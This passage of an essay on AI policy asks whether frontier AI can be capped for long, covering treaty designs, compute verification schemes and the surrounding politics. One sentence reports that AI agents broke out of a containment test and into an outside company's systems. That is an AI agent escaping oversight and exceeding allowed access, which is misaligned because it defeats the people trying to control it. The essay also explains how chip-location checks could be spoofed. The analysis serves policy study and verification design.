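The first figure may be too low. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to distill and less worth stealing. This could raise the figure considerably if distillation explains why China trails by less than its shortage of chips would suggest, but it would not make the control permanent.

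A lasting lockdown therefore needs China to agree, or needs someone to force it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks agreement is less hopeless than people assume. He gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing then lowers the risk if your rival is also racing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if your rival holds back.

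Each country then does best by copying the other, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing, unlike in an ordinary arms race. But the example depends on both governments believing numbers like these. A government that thought the risk was near zero would race whatever its rival did.

### Whether a lead becomes surveillance

Leicht gives little detail about how AI would enforce the controls, although his conclusion depends on it. Even a follower who is years behind can eventually reach any given ability, so the leader can't rely on pulling further ahead and has to find the follower's project and stop it.

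AI should make some of this easier because it can read satellite images, customs records and electricity data much faster than human analysts. The largest projects have also become more conspicuous. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade.

But analysts often lack data rather than time to read it. When Cottier and Bye studied Huawei's site at Horinger, they knew its location and had photographs of the roofs, yet their high estimate was four times their low one. A cleverer analyst might narrow that range but could not see a rack of smuggled chips in a basement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring other countries' compute, which suggests that the current means are inadequate.

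Research is even harder to monitor. Carlsmith thinks the United States might become confident that China was not building new data centres, but could hardly be sure that no secret team was improving algorithms on undetected chips. That team would also have AI and could use it to hide.

The enforcer would also need to trust its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to contain them. A government that used similar agents to police everyone else's AI would give them wide access to foreign networks, and would need to be much surer of their behaviour than anyone is today.

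A lead in AI might instead become a military advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Carlsmith considers this arrangement dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while countries cannot defend their data centres. It could also start a war.

Leicht is probably right that AI would help the government control large data centres. His claim about small projects and research, however, depends on AI systems that do not exist yet. They may arrive soon, but anyone who wants to rely on them has to keep building more powerful AI. Most people who want lasting limits are trying to prevent that, so their designs mainly use inspectors and counting.

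### Caps on training and a register of chips

The MIRI draft treaty is among the most detailed of these designs. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to bring in every other country. It would sort new training runs by how many arithmetic operations they used:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
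| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

This is a severe limit. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves half of that in practice, a training run of *C* operations takes *t* seconds, where

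*t* = *C* / (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could carry out a run that needed approval without much trouble, since 10²² operations would take about a week. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

To make the limits work, officials would have to find the chips companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues don't think a voluntary register would be enough, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. The researchers propose combining sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spying. New chips are easier to register because so few factories make them.

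Some designers want chips to report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds and *c* is the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct* / 2

A chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This check requires no visit and reveals only the chip's rough location. But anyone who extracts the chip's key can reply from somewhere else, so the scheme, like the Clipper chip, relies on a secret staying inside hardware that the user controls.

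Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, but companies and armies will not want to show them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a way round this. The data centre keeps records of its work and gives the inspector only a hash of each one. The hash reveals nothing about the record, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Later the inspector picks some records at random. The operator feeds them into a sealed computer, which checks them and releases only an answer in a form both sides have agreed on.

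Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a fraction *q* of the records conceal forbidden work and the inspector checks *m* of them, the chance *P* of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If 1% of the records hide forbidden work, 300 checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, as long as the sealed computer can recognise such work. The scheme cannot help with a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

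*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, concluded that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install purpose-built hardware in each data centre and build another data centre that both sides trusted. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes automating more of the work in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Chips would report to an international agency how much computing they do. The agency would agree limits with its members, and each country would then make those limits law.

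### How long a cap would hold

Any fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in a little over four years. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, that would take two years and seven months.

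Scher and colleagues would combine their cap with a ban on research that makes AI more capable or helps people evade inspection. They do not present the cap alone as a lasting limit. They worry about sudden advances as much as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary improvement.

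They think a research ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview these researchers, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. This would be much more intrusive than counting chips. The NSA tried to restrain a far smaller field in the 1970s, and mathematicians kept publishing much as before, although the NSA never had a treaty or criminal penalties to support its effort.

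Carlsmith is less optimistic about restricting research. He uses an older estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but automated research could speed it up again. He thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building catastrophic AI, but he doubts that this could last for decades.

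A cap could also tighten over time. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes limits under which a skilled and well-funded team would always need a set length of time to build gravely dangerous AI. As methods improved, officials would lower the cap to preserve that delay. This would avoid the mistake of the supercomputer rules, which kept the same threshold for years while computers changed. But it would replace a number anyone can check with a forecast that rival governments would argue about. Lowering the cap would also eventually require taking away models and chips that people already use.

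### What happens when a government changes its mind

A country can also leave the treaty. The MIRI treaty would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing models, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could throw out the inspectors and start training with those chips almost at once. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, they think a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone else would lose the AI they use now.

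*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, assumes that any deal will eventually end. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it aims to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario concludes that even a well-run complete stop "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. It cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which fell apart after 30 years.

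Under their plan, the United States and China would pause AI development and then resume it slowly. Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms but keep their weights closed. To deter either country from leaving the agreement, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize or destroy them. This is ingenious, but either government seems unlikely to accept it.

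The earlier cases give little reason to expect controls to last more than a decade or so. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after three years and has reversed its chip policy towards China several times in four years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but most of its members don't badly want the weapon they agreed to give up. A cap on AI would deny them technology that their companies, hospitals and armies would all find useful.

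### The politics in late 2026

Some American lawmakers want a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to prohibit it and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would have to seek similar bans abroad. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

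*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than usual. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already qualify. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what worries the bill's supporters but harder to test.

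Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) notes that Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, which makes some AI law much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

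More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have asked for milder measures, signing an open letter that calls on the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with rules that Washington could impose alone. Companies might have to spend 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, or they might have to do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Both rules would slow frontier development without permanently capping it.

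Governments have agreed on very little internationally. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

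Signatories of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that they set no deadlines or common limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Every serious design for a lasting cap starts with the United States and China, so the proposed treaties depend on political conditions that do not currently exist.

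### Would a long ban need a police state?

*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that governments probably could not agree on a global ban, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. On the second point, Belrose refers readers to Matthew Barnett's writing on what an indefinite pause would require.

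The argument is that as better chips and algorithms lower costs, more people can afford to train a dangerous model, and each country can get rich by letting them. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, and the reward for hosting forbidden AI might be much larger. To maintain the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers and censor ordinary research papers in every country.

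Belrose expects a ban in only some countries to fail because researchers would move abroad or rent foreign computers, and the least cautious would go first. If governments restricted training but not chip-making, and the price performance of chips kept doubling every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. Lifting the ban would then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, with little time to react.

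The opposing view is that ordinary regulation has held back other technologies without a police state. American companies started building hardly any nuclear power stations for decades after the late 1970s, largely because regulators kept making them more expensive. Laws and professional disapproval have kept people from cloning humans, and China jailed a scientist who edited the genes of embryos. A reader who replied to *AI pause will likely backfire* added that nuclear weapons had stayed mostly contained without a world government.

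These examples show that a few rules can discourage investors and scientists from developing something new. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places, and a company that needs billions of dollars cannot easily work in secret. But American regulators held back new reactors only at home, and China went on building them. Once a technology works, copying it is far easier than inventing it, and an AI model is unusually easy to copy.

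Both sides are probably right about different periods. For the first few years of a cap, inspectors would need to watch only large data centres and chip factories, which is no more oppressive than nuclear inspection. If algorithms kept improving, they would later have to watch small clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not even be possible. They hope a research ban would keep it from becoming necessary, but Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident no one was doing illicit research would itself require very frightening surveillance.

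### Who would hold the power

Even a ban that spared ordinary people would give its enforcers a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for someone who expects AI to remain a tool that many companies sell.

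Carlsmith distinguishes between approving a technology and owning it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, so airlines and manufacturers keep competing. A national AI regulator could work the same way. But hostile countries would not trust a shared regulator, because an American company seeking approval for a new model would have to reveal its methods to international inspectors, some of whom might pass them to China.

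That pushes countries towards sharing everything or letting one power decide for the rest. Carlsmith worries most about the second, in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain military dominance and then enforces the limits on everyone else. Leicht thinks a similar mechanism would make a lockdown stable. The controls would last because nobody could challenge the country that ran them, which also means nobody could correct its mistakes or remove it if it became a tyranny.

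Leicht's remedies would reduce this danger inside the United States, because Congress, the courts and independent evaluators could expose abuses and reverse bad decisions. They could also reverse good decisions, so a lockdown with proper oversight would be easier to lift and probably shorter. The remedies would not help foreigners, who could not vote for the people in charge or easily sue them.

### Resilience instead of control

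Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should prepare for the spread of dangerous abilities instead of trying to prevent it. Hospitals would patch their software faster, companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies would get better at spotting outbreaks. These defences work whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that limiting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because one stolen model or shared flaw can affect everyone.

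Scher and colleagues reply that defence will sometimes be too slow or too expensive. A biological attack might cost very little compared with protecting a whole population against it. Even where defenders can win in the end, as they perhaps can in cybersecurity, attackers may get powerful AI before anyone has fixed the weak points.

Governments can do some of both, and IFP recommends investing in resilience while also funding research on verification. But the two approaches conflict over who may use the best models. Defenders need these models to find flaws, and the June order cut allied governments off from one for weeks. The restrictions on code-breaking have already hindered some cryptographers who design new encryption.

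For hacking, the record so far supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since limits on Mythos 5 gave software companies about five months to make repairs. Engineered diseases are harder to defend against because distributing a vaccine takes months even after scientists have one, so a lasting limit would be most valuable there. But an attacker may need only a good enough model running on modest hardware, which training caps and chip registers become less able to prevent each year.
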